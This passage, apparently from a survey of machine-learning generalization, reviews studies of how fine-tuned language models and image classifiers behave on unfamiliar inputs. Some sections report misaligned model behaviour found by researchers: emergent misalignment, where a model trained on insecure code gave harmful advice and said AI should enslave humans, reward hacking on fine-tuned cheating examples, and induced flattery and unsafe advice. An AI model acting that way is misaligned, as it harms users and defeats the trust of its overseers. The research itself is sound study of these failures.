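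## Language models fine-tuned on data that fits more than one behaviour

The term "out-of-distribution" is hard to apply to language models because their training data comes from much of the internet, so almost any text a researcher might show them resembles something in it. *Broadening the training set for alignment* points out that the term is clear for a network that approximates a function of ordinary numbers, where one can measure how far a new number lies from the training data. Sequences of text have no comparable ordering. One could use a model's *perplexity*, which is high when the model predicts a text badly, but defining unfamiliar text this way is nearly circular.

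The idea of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input becomes usable again with fine-tuning, because the dataset can be small enough to check. It may contain only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, so a researcher can confirm that every prompt asks for an answer in English. A prompt that asks for Spanish is then OOD relative to the fine-tuning data, even though the model read plenty of Spanish in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. In all the experiments below, "OOD" has this relative sense.

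Pretraining also supplies candidate generalizations. The small networks trained on brackets had to learn a counting rule or a nesting rule from scratch, but a pretrained model can already answer in English, obey an instruction, flatter a user or write like a Victorian naturalist. If a fine-tuning dataset fits several of these behaviours, training only has to make one of them more likely.

### An early test with reward models

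Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, studied this with reward models, models that judge which of two responses better follows an instruction. They cite several lines of evidence that fine-tuning mostly draws out concepts a model already has. They fine-tuned models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, in 69 pairings.

In the first results, LLaMA-30B, an open model, learned to judge answers to Python programming problems and then judged answers about US history with 84 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The model may have learned to prefer whichever response follows the instruction, but the training examples fitted other preferences too, because in ordinary data a response that follows the instruction also tends to be helpful, accurate and typical of internet text.

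Clymer and colleagues therefore wrote tests in which these preferences conflict. In one, the prompt includes an instruction not to do something but mentions a 100-dollar reward for doing it. The reward models often scored the response that disobeyed and took the money higher. They also scored accurate answers higher when the instruction was to give inaccurate ones, and they favoured answers that repeated common human misconceptions.

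These errors had a pattern. The fine-tuned model chose the response with the lower perplexity on 70 per cent of the test examples, slightly more often than it chose the response that followed the instruction (66 per cent). It probably wasn't using perplexity itself. If it had been, models trained on data where the lower-perplexity response was usually correct should have chosen such responses most often, but the correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning picks up whatever features are common in pretraining text, but they call their evidence for this weak.

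Models of different sizes did well and badly on mostly the same tests. Across the 69 pairings, LLaMA-30B's accuracy correlated at 0.95 with that of a model less than half its size and at 0.74 with that of a model a tenth its size. The difficulty of the tests explains little of this, because LLaMA-30B could do most of them almost perfectly after training on examples of them.

### Two behaviours that agree in training

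Experiments from 2026 applied the design of the bracket and grammar experiments to large language models, mostly a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Two behaviours again match on every training prompt and differ on the test prompts, but here the model already has one of them before the training starts. The researchers tested whether training a model only on prompts where it already behaves well can change how it behaves on other prompts.

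In one setting, each training prompt contained an instruction to respond according to the metadata, a tag for English, and an ordinary question, such as how to make a cake. The researchers trained a model to imitate another model's English answers to these prompts. Before this training, the model already answered them in English more than 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers then changed the tag to Spanish, the trained model still answered in English. The other model would have answered in Spanish, so the trained model can't have copied this behaviour from it.

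When the researchers swapped the languages, the effect disappeared. A model trained on prompts with Spanish tags still answered in English when the tag asked for English. The table shows other pairs.

| Training prompts | Test prompts | Did the model switch to ignoring the new instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| English tag | Spanish tag | Yes |
| Spanish tag | English tag | No |
| English, French or German tag | Spanish tag | No |
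| English, British English or Scottish English tag | Spanish tag | Yes |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | Yes |
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | No |
| Solve a maths problem correctly | Play a careless student and make a mistake | Yes |

In the third row, the training data includes three languages, so "always answer in English" no longer fits and the model has to keep using the tag. It could still have learned to follow every tag except the Spanish one, but it didn't. Training on three varieties of English doesn't have this effect, presumably because "answer in some kind of English" still fits nearly all the data. Qin and colleagues' grammar networks likewise applied a rule to new sentences only after training on varied ones.

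The direction matters even when training includes only one language. The researchers' best guess is that this happens because Qwen saw far more English than Spanish in pretraining, but they find this explanation unsatisfying because they thought of it only after seeing the result. They also point to weight decay, which can remove the response to an input that never varies, as in the earlier two-input example. A version of that example for language tags gives an asymmetric result.

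Let the output be $a + bt$, where $+1$ means English, $-1$ means Spanish, and $t$ is 0 for an English tag and 1 for a Spanish one. A model that follows the tag has $a = 1$ and $b = -2$. Training on English tags alone requires only $a = 1$, so weight decay shrinks $b$ to zero and the model outputs $+1$ for every prompt. Training on Spanish tags alone requires $a + b = -1$. The smallest weights that satisfy this are $a = b = -\tfrac12$, so the model also favours Spanish when given an English tag, but more weakly, with an output of $-\tfrac12$. The two cases differ because this setup treats English as the default that a tag has to override.

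This sketch still predicts some switching in the Spanish case, where the experiment found none. It also doesn't explain why the model kept its other abilities. As the researchers point out, the training prompts didn't exercise most of those either, so weight decay should have worn them away too.

### What makes switching more likely

Training methods differ in whose answers the model learns from. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given answers. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and makes the highly scored ones more likely. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* calls the first method off-policy and the second on-policy. The 2026 experiments compared supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers, *self-distillation* (fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers) and two forms of reinforcement learning. All four could make a model switch,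 and imitating another model did so most often.

The form of the prompt mattered at least as much. Some prompts contained both branches of a rule, for example "write like a seven-year-old if the year is 2025, and formally otherwise", and then gave the year. If every training prompt gave 2025, the model almost always kept writing like a seven-year-old when the year was 2026. When the researchers removed the rule and told the model directly how to write, it did this much less often. Both versions require the same behaviour, so knowing the behaviours alone isn't enough to predict the outcome.

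Small changes of wording could also reverse a result. In a test on *reward hacking*, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, the researchers fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on examples of such cheating. When the training prompts included an explicit request to cheat, the model cheated much less on later prompts that included an instruction not to. Expressing the request as a flag set to 0 or 1 removed this benefit, but rephrasing the test prompt restored it without further training. The rule the model had learned therefore depended partly on the wording of the prompt.

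Adding general examples of instruction-following to the training data didn't prevent switching, even when they made up 90 per cent of it. Larger Qwen models switched more readily than smaller ones, contrary to what the researchers expected. The researchers also repeated some settings ten times with different seeds. The number of training steps before a model switched varied, by up to about a factor of four in the least stable setting, so chance affected at least the timing.

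### Whether the models had just become worse at following instructions

A reader of the results proposed a more mundane explanation, that imitation training may damage instruction-following in general and that ignoring a Spanish tag is one effect of this damage. Thinking Machines had found that fine-tuning a Qwen model on its own outputs lowered its score on a test of instruction-following. If this explanation is right, the model hasn't adopted the rule "always answer in English".

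The researchers originally counted a switch only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This was a weak safeguard because answering multiple-choice questions takes little instruction-following. After the objection, they added the same requirement for a test of difficult reasoning and a test of following complex instructions. Most of their conclusions held, and self-distillation compared better than before because it did less damage to other abilities.

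They also replied that models trained with a low learning rate, which changes the weights more gradually, often switched behaviour with little loss of general performance. Where performance did drop, a handful of examples (ten, say) often restored it without undoing the switch. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* suggests that imitating another model forces the trained model to reason in an unfamiliar style. It similarly reports that a little training in the original style, on unrelated data, recovers most of the lost performance.

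The varied tags are also evidence against the objection. If imitation training only weakened instruction-following, models trained on English, French and German tags should have started to ignore the Spanish tag too. General damage may still explain some cases, particularly at high learning rates.

### Reinforcement learning as a choice among policies

Suppose a model already contains several complete ways of behaving, and training only changes how often it uses each one. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give this idea a precise form. A *policy* here is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible responses $y$ to each prompt $x$. The model is a weighted mixture of $N$ policies:

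$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

The policies are conditional in that each can behave differently on different kinds of prompt. Let $r_i$ be the average reward that policy $i$ earns on the training prompts, and let $\bar R = \sum_i w_i r_i$ be the average for the whole mixture. Reinforcement learning that adjusts only the numbers $\eta_i$ follows

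$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R).$$

Policies that earn more than the average gain weight and the others lose it. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, unless all the rewards are equal, the weight of every policy that falls short of the best reward eventually goes to zero. If several policies share the best reward, the one that started with more weight pulls further ahead, because for two such policies

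$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar R),$$

where $r^*$ is the best reward. Nothing in these equations refers to how a policy behaves on prompts outside the training set.

Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on responses from two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice science questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob does the reverse. The questions are the same under both labels. Each character begins by giving its name, so anyone can see which policy produced a response. After fine-tuning, the model responded as each character about half the time.

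Reinforcement learning on questions with label A then raised Alice's share to nearly 100 per cent. Accuracy on label A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, close to the original Gemma's 65 per cent. On label B it fell from 40 per cent to zero, because Alice refuses those questions. Training on label B had the opposite effect. These figures are averages over five seeds.

Accuracy did not double when Alice's share doubled, because the researchers measured it by always taking the model's most likely response, which exaggerates small imbalances between the two characters. When they sampled responses at random instead, doubling her share raised accuracy from 30 to 60 per cent in a preliminary run.

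A larger version had six labels and 20 policies, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer. Training rewarded correct answers on labels A, D and F. Only one policy answers all three, while nine answer two, nine answer one, and one answers none. The policy that answers all three completely replaced the others, even the nine that answer two. Accuracy rose to about 60 per cent on the trained labels and fell to zero on the other three.

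In a third version, the labels were years, and each policy stopped answering after 2024, 2025 or 2026. The initial fine-tuning data gave these policies shares of 80, 15 and 5 per cent. On questions labelled 2025, the two later policies earn the same reward, and the equation for ties predicts that the more common one, which stopped after 2025, will pull ahead. It did, making up 81 per cent of responses after training. Further training on questions labelled 2026 raised the share of the policy that stopped after 2026 to 96 per cent. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero.

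This is a very clear case of a few discrete rules, but the researchers put the rules there. The experiments show that a model can work this way, but not whether ordinary models do. The results were similar with other models, with two different question sets in place of the labels, and with policies that differed in their reasoning language instead of a name. The language version worked less well, because the model sometimes reverted to English and occasionally answered questions it should have refused. Barzdukas and colleagues found it hard to make several of these changes at once.

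"Follow the tag" and "always answer in English" earn the same reward on prompts with an English tag. Under the mixture model's equations, if a model contained only these two policies, reinforcement learning would leave their weights unchanged and never make the model switch. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning caused fewer switches than imitation did. Explaining the switches that did happen requires some further preference, such as the effect of weight decay.

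### Old bird names and the nineteenth century

In the next experiment, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 208 examples in which it gave a bird species a name that was current in the nineteenth century but is not today. They did not give the model a second behaviour to choose, but afterwards it often behaved as if it were living in that century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said the United States had 38 states. The researchers call this *weird generalization*.

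A model that learned to use the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. A model that learned to name only Israeli dishes gave more pro-Israel answers to political questions. Some of the experiments had similar results on open models, so these effects aren't limited to GPT-4.1.

Their explanation compares three candidate generalizations: the ordinary modern assistant, an assistant with a nineteenth-century persona, and an assistant that has this persona only when someone asks about birds. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each, given the data $D$, is proportional to

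$$P(D \mid M)\,P(M).$$

The first factor rules out the modern assistant. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant would use an archaic name 1 per cent of the time and a nineteenth-century persona 50 per cent of the time. Over 208 examples, the data would favour the persona by a factor of $50^{208}$, or about $10^{353}$. The third candidate fits the data as well as the second because all the examples are about birds, so only the prior $P(M)$ can separate them.

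Pretraining would give the general persona a much higher prior, because the internet contains many texts by nineteenth-century people and none by people who are from that century only when naming birds. The fine-tuning was also short and used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, so it probably relied on concepts the model already had. Betley and colleagues present this explanation as speculative and after the fact, and it doesn't let them predict how a model will generalize from a new dataset.

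The random seed can also affect how a fine-tuned model generalizes. In another of their experiments, each prompt included a code containing a number, and the model was trained to speak as the US president with that number. It was then tested on numbers that weren't in the training data. With some seeds, the model learned to pick the right president every time, but with others it never did. In the successful runs, accuracy jumped suddenly from chance to perfect, with no visible change in the training loss.

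### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of narrow training changing a model's behaviour more broadly comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026). In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful advice in response to harmless questions and said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

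Three control experiments narrow down the cause. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same insecure code also didn't produce it when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. This last result is the most informative because the answers are identical and only the apparent reason for them differs. The researchers hypothesize that the model generalizes from the intention that the examples imply.

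The training data again fits at least two behaviours equally well, "write insecure code" and "be malicious". Training may produce the second because it requires a smaller change to the weights. In the bird-name work, Betley and colleagues report a comparison of models fine-tuned on malicious medical advice. Among models with the same success on the training examples, those that misbehaved only about medicine had a larger *parameter norm*, roughly the overall size of the weights that training adjusted. If training tends to make small changes, it will reach the general behaviour first.

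This shifts the question to why general malice takes a smaller change than malice only about medicine. Presumably a model trained on text about many malicious people already has a single concept of malice, but no ready-made concept of a person who is malicious only about medicine. The effect doesn't require special training that makes models safe and helpful. Betley, Warncke and colleagues found it in a model that had only been pretrained, once they placed the questions inside program code so that the model would answer them.

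The model shows the general behaviour in only 20 per cent of its answers, so "the model became malicious" is a poor description of any single response. The rate also depends on how closely a question resembles the training data. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers more often when asked to respond in Python code or another data format. In a second experiment, the model was trained on lists of numbers with unpleasant associations, and the effect was strongest for questions worded like those in the training data.

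### Sports teams and politics

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) tested whether training a model to prefer Southern sports teams also moves its politics to the right. People associate the American South with conservative politics and the coasts with liberal politics, so the model should move right if narrow training activates whatever is associated with the data. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 examples that named a Southern team as its favourite and another on 98 examples that named a coastal team. He chose nine political questions in advance and asked for answers from 0 to 9.

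Both models moved away from the original in much the same way instead of splitting as predicted, and neither moved clearly to the left or right. Both expressed more support for the right to bear arms, a conservative position, and for abortion, a liberal one. They often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, where the original model had answered 5.

The similarity suggests a shared cause. Both datasets taught the model to state a preference, whereas the original model tended to say that as an AI it had none. Terry considers this explanation and a less interesting one, that the training made the models partly incoherent. When he asked them to explain extreme answers, they sometimes contradicted themselves, said they had meant another number or produced nonsense. With one training run per dataset, the experiment can't separate these explanations from chance.

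Training on political content does shift a model's views in the expected direction. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* fine-tuned models on liberal or conservative conversations and found that the shift weakened as questions moved further from the training topics, though the training still affected a separate task that measures gender bias. Perhaps a team's home region is too weak a hint of political opinion, since conservatives and liberals both support teams from Texas. Archaic bird names, by contrast, are very strong evidence of a historical period.

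### Behaviour that stays with the training prompt

Fine-tuning examples often share a *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. The training data then fit both learning the behaviour in general and learning it only for that prompt. For example, OpenAI rewarded metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona, but the behaviour spread to other personas, and its chatbot began to mention goblins where they weren't relevant.

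Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe that episode in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* and studied it systematically. They trained two small models on each of four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and flattering the user, with each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. For each one they measured *narrowness*, the rate of the behaviour under its training prompt minus the average rate under other prompts. A model that mentions goblins in 90 per cent of responses under its own prompt and 20 per cent under the others has a narrowness of 70 percentage points.

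When a model was trained to show the behaviour under one prompt, it sometimes showed it almost only under that prompt, but training under prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made the behaviour appear under nearly all prompts. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour even when a prompt asks for a different one. In their account, training under a prompt that resembles the default changes what all the personas share, so the behaviour spreads.

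To test this, before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The greater the distance, the narrower the later behaviour tended to be. The average correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other, so distance accounted for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in the first and a third in the second.

They then changed the distance directly. Using ordinary web text, they trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it did by default, then taught it to flatter users under that prompt. The narrowness of the flattery fell from 26 points to under 6. Matching the playful prompt to another persona also made behaviour spread more, but always less than matching it to the default did. This is better evidence than the correlations, which could have reflected some other difference between the prompts.

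A learned behaviour can depend on a prompt that has no connection with it. In other experiments, models learned to answer playfully and in French while every training prompt opened with an irrelevant statement. Without that statement, the traits became weaker or vanished. An irrelevant system prompt also reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, as did training with one bland system prompt and testing with another. However, irrelevant prompts made traits spread further in an experiment with maths problems in Spanish. Most of these comparisons used one seed per condition.

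If a model rarely shows a behaviour in a test, it may never have learned the behaviour, or it may have learned it only for prompts that look like the training prompts. A test that changes the system prompt and the question together can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether anyone could have listed the outcomes

In the language-tag experiments, the researchers listed both possible behaviours before training any models. The list was short more because of the prompt than the network, since a model given a question with a Spanish tag can do little except answer in Spanish or English. Predicting which behaviour would result was harder. The researchers found useful trends, such as the effect of varied tags, but they doubt that any short theory covers all their cases, because replacing elephants and cats with plants and animals was enough to change the result.

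Open-ended behaviour is a better test, and people have predicted it poorly. Turner, Soligo and colleagues note in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the discovery of emergent misalignment was published found the result highly unexpected. Terry made a prediction using the same reasoning that explains the bird names, and it was wrong. Because that reasoning fits the successes and would also have fit the opposite result in Terry's experiment, it doesn't show that only a few generalizations were plausible.

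Experience does seem to help people anticipate more of these generalizations. The German city names applied the same idea as the bird names and also worked. After the first report on insecure code, other groups produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad advice about medicine, finance, law and extreme sports. There is now good reason to consider general malice one of the main possible outcomes of fine-tuning a model on subtly harmful advice.

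Once the behaviour has a name, its extent is fairly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users on one topic, then measured how often they did so on others. They transformed both rates with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and found that they lie close to a straight line:

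$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{ID}})$$

Here $p_{\text{ID}}$ is the rate on the training topic and $p_{\text{OOD}}$ is the rate on another topic. With invented values of $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$, a model that gives unsafe advice 50 per cent of the time on the training topic would give it about 31 per cent of the time on the other topic. If the rate on the training topic were 90 per cent, the rate on the other would be about 61 per cent.

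For each of 14 pairs of topics, one line explained at least 90 per cent of the variation across all five models. It was less accurate for models left out of the fit, explaining a median of 94 per cent of the variation for flattery and 67 per cent for unsafe advice. Weight decay and LoRA barely changed the slope, so they limited the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned in the first place. Training only the last few layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice but not for flattery.

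This is good evidence that behaviour varies along a few axes, at least for traits that researchers already know to measure. It can't reveal unexpected traits, because the judge (another language model) sorted responses only into those that showed the trait being measured, those that didn't and those that made no sense. This sorting would not have detected a model that had also started answering as if it were 1870. Most fine-tuning experiments share this limitation, so there may be more possible outcomes than they show.

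A fairer test would ask forecasters to list possible outcomes before training and give each a probability, with some probability left over for outcomes not on the list. Judges who hadn't seen the training data would then describe how the model had changed. If unlisted outcomes occurred more often than the forecasters had predicted, the list would be too short. On present evidence, that would probably happen with a new kind of dataset, and much less often with one that resembles a published case.

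## How accurate models can be outside their training distribution

Even if forecasters knew every rule a network might follow on unfamiliar inputs and how likely each one was, they wouldn't know how often the network would be right, because that also depends on how well each rule works on those inputs.

### Two limits on accuracy

Let $p_i$ be the probability that training produces rule $i$, and $a_i$ the accuracy of that rule on some set of OOD inputs. The expected accuracy of a newly trained network is

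$$\bar a = \sum_i p_i a_i \le \max_i a_i.$$

Expected accuracy is the average of the accuracies of the rules a model might learn, weighted by how often training produces each rule, so it can't exceed the accuracy of the best rule. For example, suppose that in a test with 100 foreign signs, ignoring the text gives 70 right answers and substituting the most similar known sign gives 55. If 60 per cent of training runs produce a model that ignores the text and 40 per cent produce one that substitutes, the expected accuracy is $0.6 \times 70 + 0.4 \times 55 = 64$ per cent.

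The effective number of generalizations in this example is just under two. Reducing it to one could raise or lower accuracy, which would be 70 per cent if every run ignored the text and 55 per cent if every run substituted. A majority vote among many such networks would score 70 per cent, but only because the better rule is also the more common one. To do better, a network would need a third rule that ignores the text on some signs, substitutes on others, and chooses correctly between the two. That rule would count as one of the plausible generalizations only if training sometimes produced it.

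A different limit comes from what the training data can't reveal. Imagine two possible worlds that agree on all the training data but have different correct answers for a fraction $d$ of the test inputs. A learner sees the same data in both worlds, so it gives the same answers in both (or, if it uses randomness, has the same chance of giving each answer). On a disputed input it can't be right in both. Its accuracies in the two worlds, $A_1$ and $A_2$, therefore satisfy

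$$A_1 + A_2 \le 2(1-d) + d = 2 - d,$$

and the lower of them is at most $1 - d/2$.

Suppose no sign in the training data has a caption, but 30 of the 100 test signs do. In one world the captions repeat what the pictogram means, and in the other they cancel it. The worlds disagree on the 30 captioned signs, so $d = 0.3$ and no learner can guarantee more than 85 per cent accuracy in both. A learner that tossed a coin for each captioned sign would average 85 per cent in either world. One that always ignored captions would score 100 per cent in the first world and 70 per cent in the second. If there were three worlds, each with a different correct answer for every captioned sign, the best possible guarantee would fall to 80 per cent.

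This limit applies to guaranteed accuracy, and a learner can beat it on average. If the first world is nine times as likely as the second, ignoring captions scores 97 per cent on average. An inductive bias that suits the real world is therefore very useful, but you can't tell from the training data whether a learner has one. More data of the same kind doesn't help, as in the red pixel example. Agreement between runs doesn't help either, because they might all ignore captions, giving an effective number of one, and all score 70 per cent in the second world.

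### A straight line through thousands of models

Large comparisons of real models show what usually happens within these limits. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models on new data from their training distribution and on data that differed in some way, then plotted one accuracy against the other. The points often lay very close to a straight line after both accuracies were transformed with $\Phi^{-1}$, which Mukherjee and colleagues used for rates of unsafe advice.

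The table gives some of their results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD results that the line accounts for. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Training data | OOD test | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs collected in the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from another source (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
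| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |

For CIFAR-10.2 the slope was 0.77. If the intercept were −0.2, a value invented for illustration, a model that scores 90 per cent on familiar photographs would score about 78 per cent on the new ones, and a model that scores 95 per cent would score about 86 per cent. Better models therefore lose less accuracy, in this example about 9 points instead of 12.

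Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data (from 1 to 80 per cent of CIFAR-10) moved it along the line but did not shift the line. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which are not neural networks, fell on the same line. In *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Miller (2022) extended the comparison to more than 60 distribution shifts, including some in text. He concluded that the drop in accuracy is probably a property of the benchmark datasets, and that new algorithms alone are unlikely to remove it.

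Miller and colleagues also offer a simple model of why a line might appear. The examples of two classes form round clouds of spread $\sigma$ centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, in a space with $D$ dimensions. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ is then right with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$. The shift moves the centre $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and multiplies the spread by $\gamma$. Substituting these values gives

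$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The final fraction is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the shift. For a random direction in 100,000 dimensions, this cosine is typically about 0.003, so every classifier lies near a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

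All of this holds only if the shift is unrelated to the features the classifiers use. If the shift affects a shortcut that some classifiers rely on heavily and others hardly use, the last term can be large and differ between classifiers, and they no longer fall on a line.

### Where the line breaks

The 2021 comparison contained clear exceptions. In one, models had to detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. Models that scored 95 per cent on hospitals in the training data scored anywhere from about 50 per cent (chance) to 95 per cent on the new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten runs didn't remove the variation. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. Giving the noise the same statistical structure as the images raised the $R^2$ to 0.93, as the researchers' theory predicts.

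*An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab), another large study from that year, trained about 12,000 image classifiers and found that OOD accuracy varied considerably among those with equal accuracy on familiar data. Classical theory bounds OOD error partly by how easily the network's internal features distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In practice, this measure predicted OOD error poorly, and some networks generalized well even though the two kinds of input were easy to tell apart.

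Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can even have lower accuracy on new data. Teney, Lin and colleagues found this with the tissue slides in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023). They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each with ten seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within most of the ten groups, higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals went with lower accuracy on the new one. The pattern vanished when they plotted all the groups together and kept only the models trained for ten passes. They found similar trade-offs on four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed this because those studies relied on different architectures for variety, and different architectures often behave alike.

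Mislabelled training data can have the same effect. In the experiments in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), accuracy inside and outside the training distribution rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. Stopping training before the networks memorized the wrong labels made the two accuracies rise together again.

The most serious challenge to the 2021 result is that a positive correlation across a whole test set can hide a negative one within part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched each OOD test set for examples on which models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse. One test used 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system that wasn't in the training data. Accuracy on these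 X-rays had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on familiar ones, but on a subset of 55,000 the correlation was −0.60.

That subset is 77 per cent of the X-rays. If accuracy on it falls by one point, accuracy on the other 23 per cent has to rise by more than 3.3 points for overall accuracy to rise, so the upward trend must come from this minority.

An algorithm chose the subset to make the correlation negative, so a negative correlation is weak evidence on its own. But the correlation was also negative for models that the algorithm hadn't used, including models with different architectures. Random subsets kept the upward trend. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend, so the chosen subset isn't just a collection of hard cases. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including some that affect the lining of the lungs. The effect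 varied a lot between datasets. When the test images were sketches of objects, the largest subset with a clear downward trend contained only 6 per cent of them.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most popular benchmarks are poor tests of whether models rely on shortcuts. In a good test, relying on a shortcut would raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it on shifted data, so the two accuracies shouldn't have a strong positive correlation. In most popular benchmarks, they do. On this view, the correlation is common partly because researchers have mostly chosen shifts under which the shortcuts still work.

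The trend is still useful for describing milder shifts. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that alters images gradually, found that larger image classifiers lost less accuracy than smaller ones. Their higher accuracy on ordinary images explained this advantage, and their extra parameters gave no further benefit.

### Whether success on one test predicts success on another

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that does well on one OOD test also does well on others, as we would expect if some models simply generalized better than others. They used two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2, with between 2.7 and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task.

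Scores on any two tests tend to rise together during training because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each checkpoint's score on every OOD test from its score on familiar data, then looked at the errors in those predictions. If a checkpoint is predicted to score 70 on one test and 60 on another but actually scores 74 and 55, its errors are +4 and −5. The correlation between these errors over many checkpoints shows whether checkpoints that do better than predicted on one test also tend to do better than predicted on the other.

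The correlations between tests followed no general pattern. Scores on the same two tests could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations didn't get stronger with model size, and neither training dataset gave clearer results than the other. A model that did well overall could still fail completely on some tests. The 30-billion-parameter OPT model averaged 86 per cent on one unfamiliar dataset but 49.7 per cent on another, where guessing scores 50.

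This inconsistency is evidence against describing these models with a single axis from poor to good generalization. It is compatible with the models following a few discrete rules, because a rule such as "accept the inference if the words overlap" can help on one test and hurt on another. Some of the inconsistency may be noise. The models learned from at most 128 examples, with three runs for each setting, and in some settings the runs differed by more than ten points even on in-distribution data. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the pretraining data included some of the test data.

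### Equally good runs that differ on unfamiliar data

Researchers knew before the 2021 study that runs that scored about the same on familiar data could differ on unfamiliar data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same sentence-pair task, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final layer. Every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on familiar data. They then tested the runs on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", and accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

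The runs were reasonably consistent on five of the test's six main categories. Most of the variation was in the sixth, where the second sentence rearranges words from the first and doesn't follow from it. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* later sorted these same 100 runs into the two clusters described earlier.

D'Amour and colleagues did something similar with image classifiers. They trained one network from scratch on ImageNet 50 times, with a different random seed each time. They also fine-tuned a larger network, pretrained on about 300 million images, on ImageNet 30 times. The table shows average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation across runs. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

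| | Trained on ImageNet only | Pretrained on more images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
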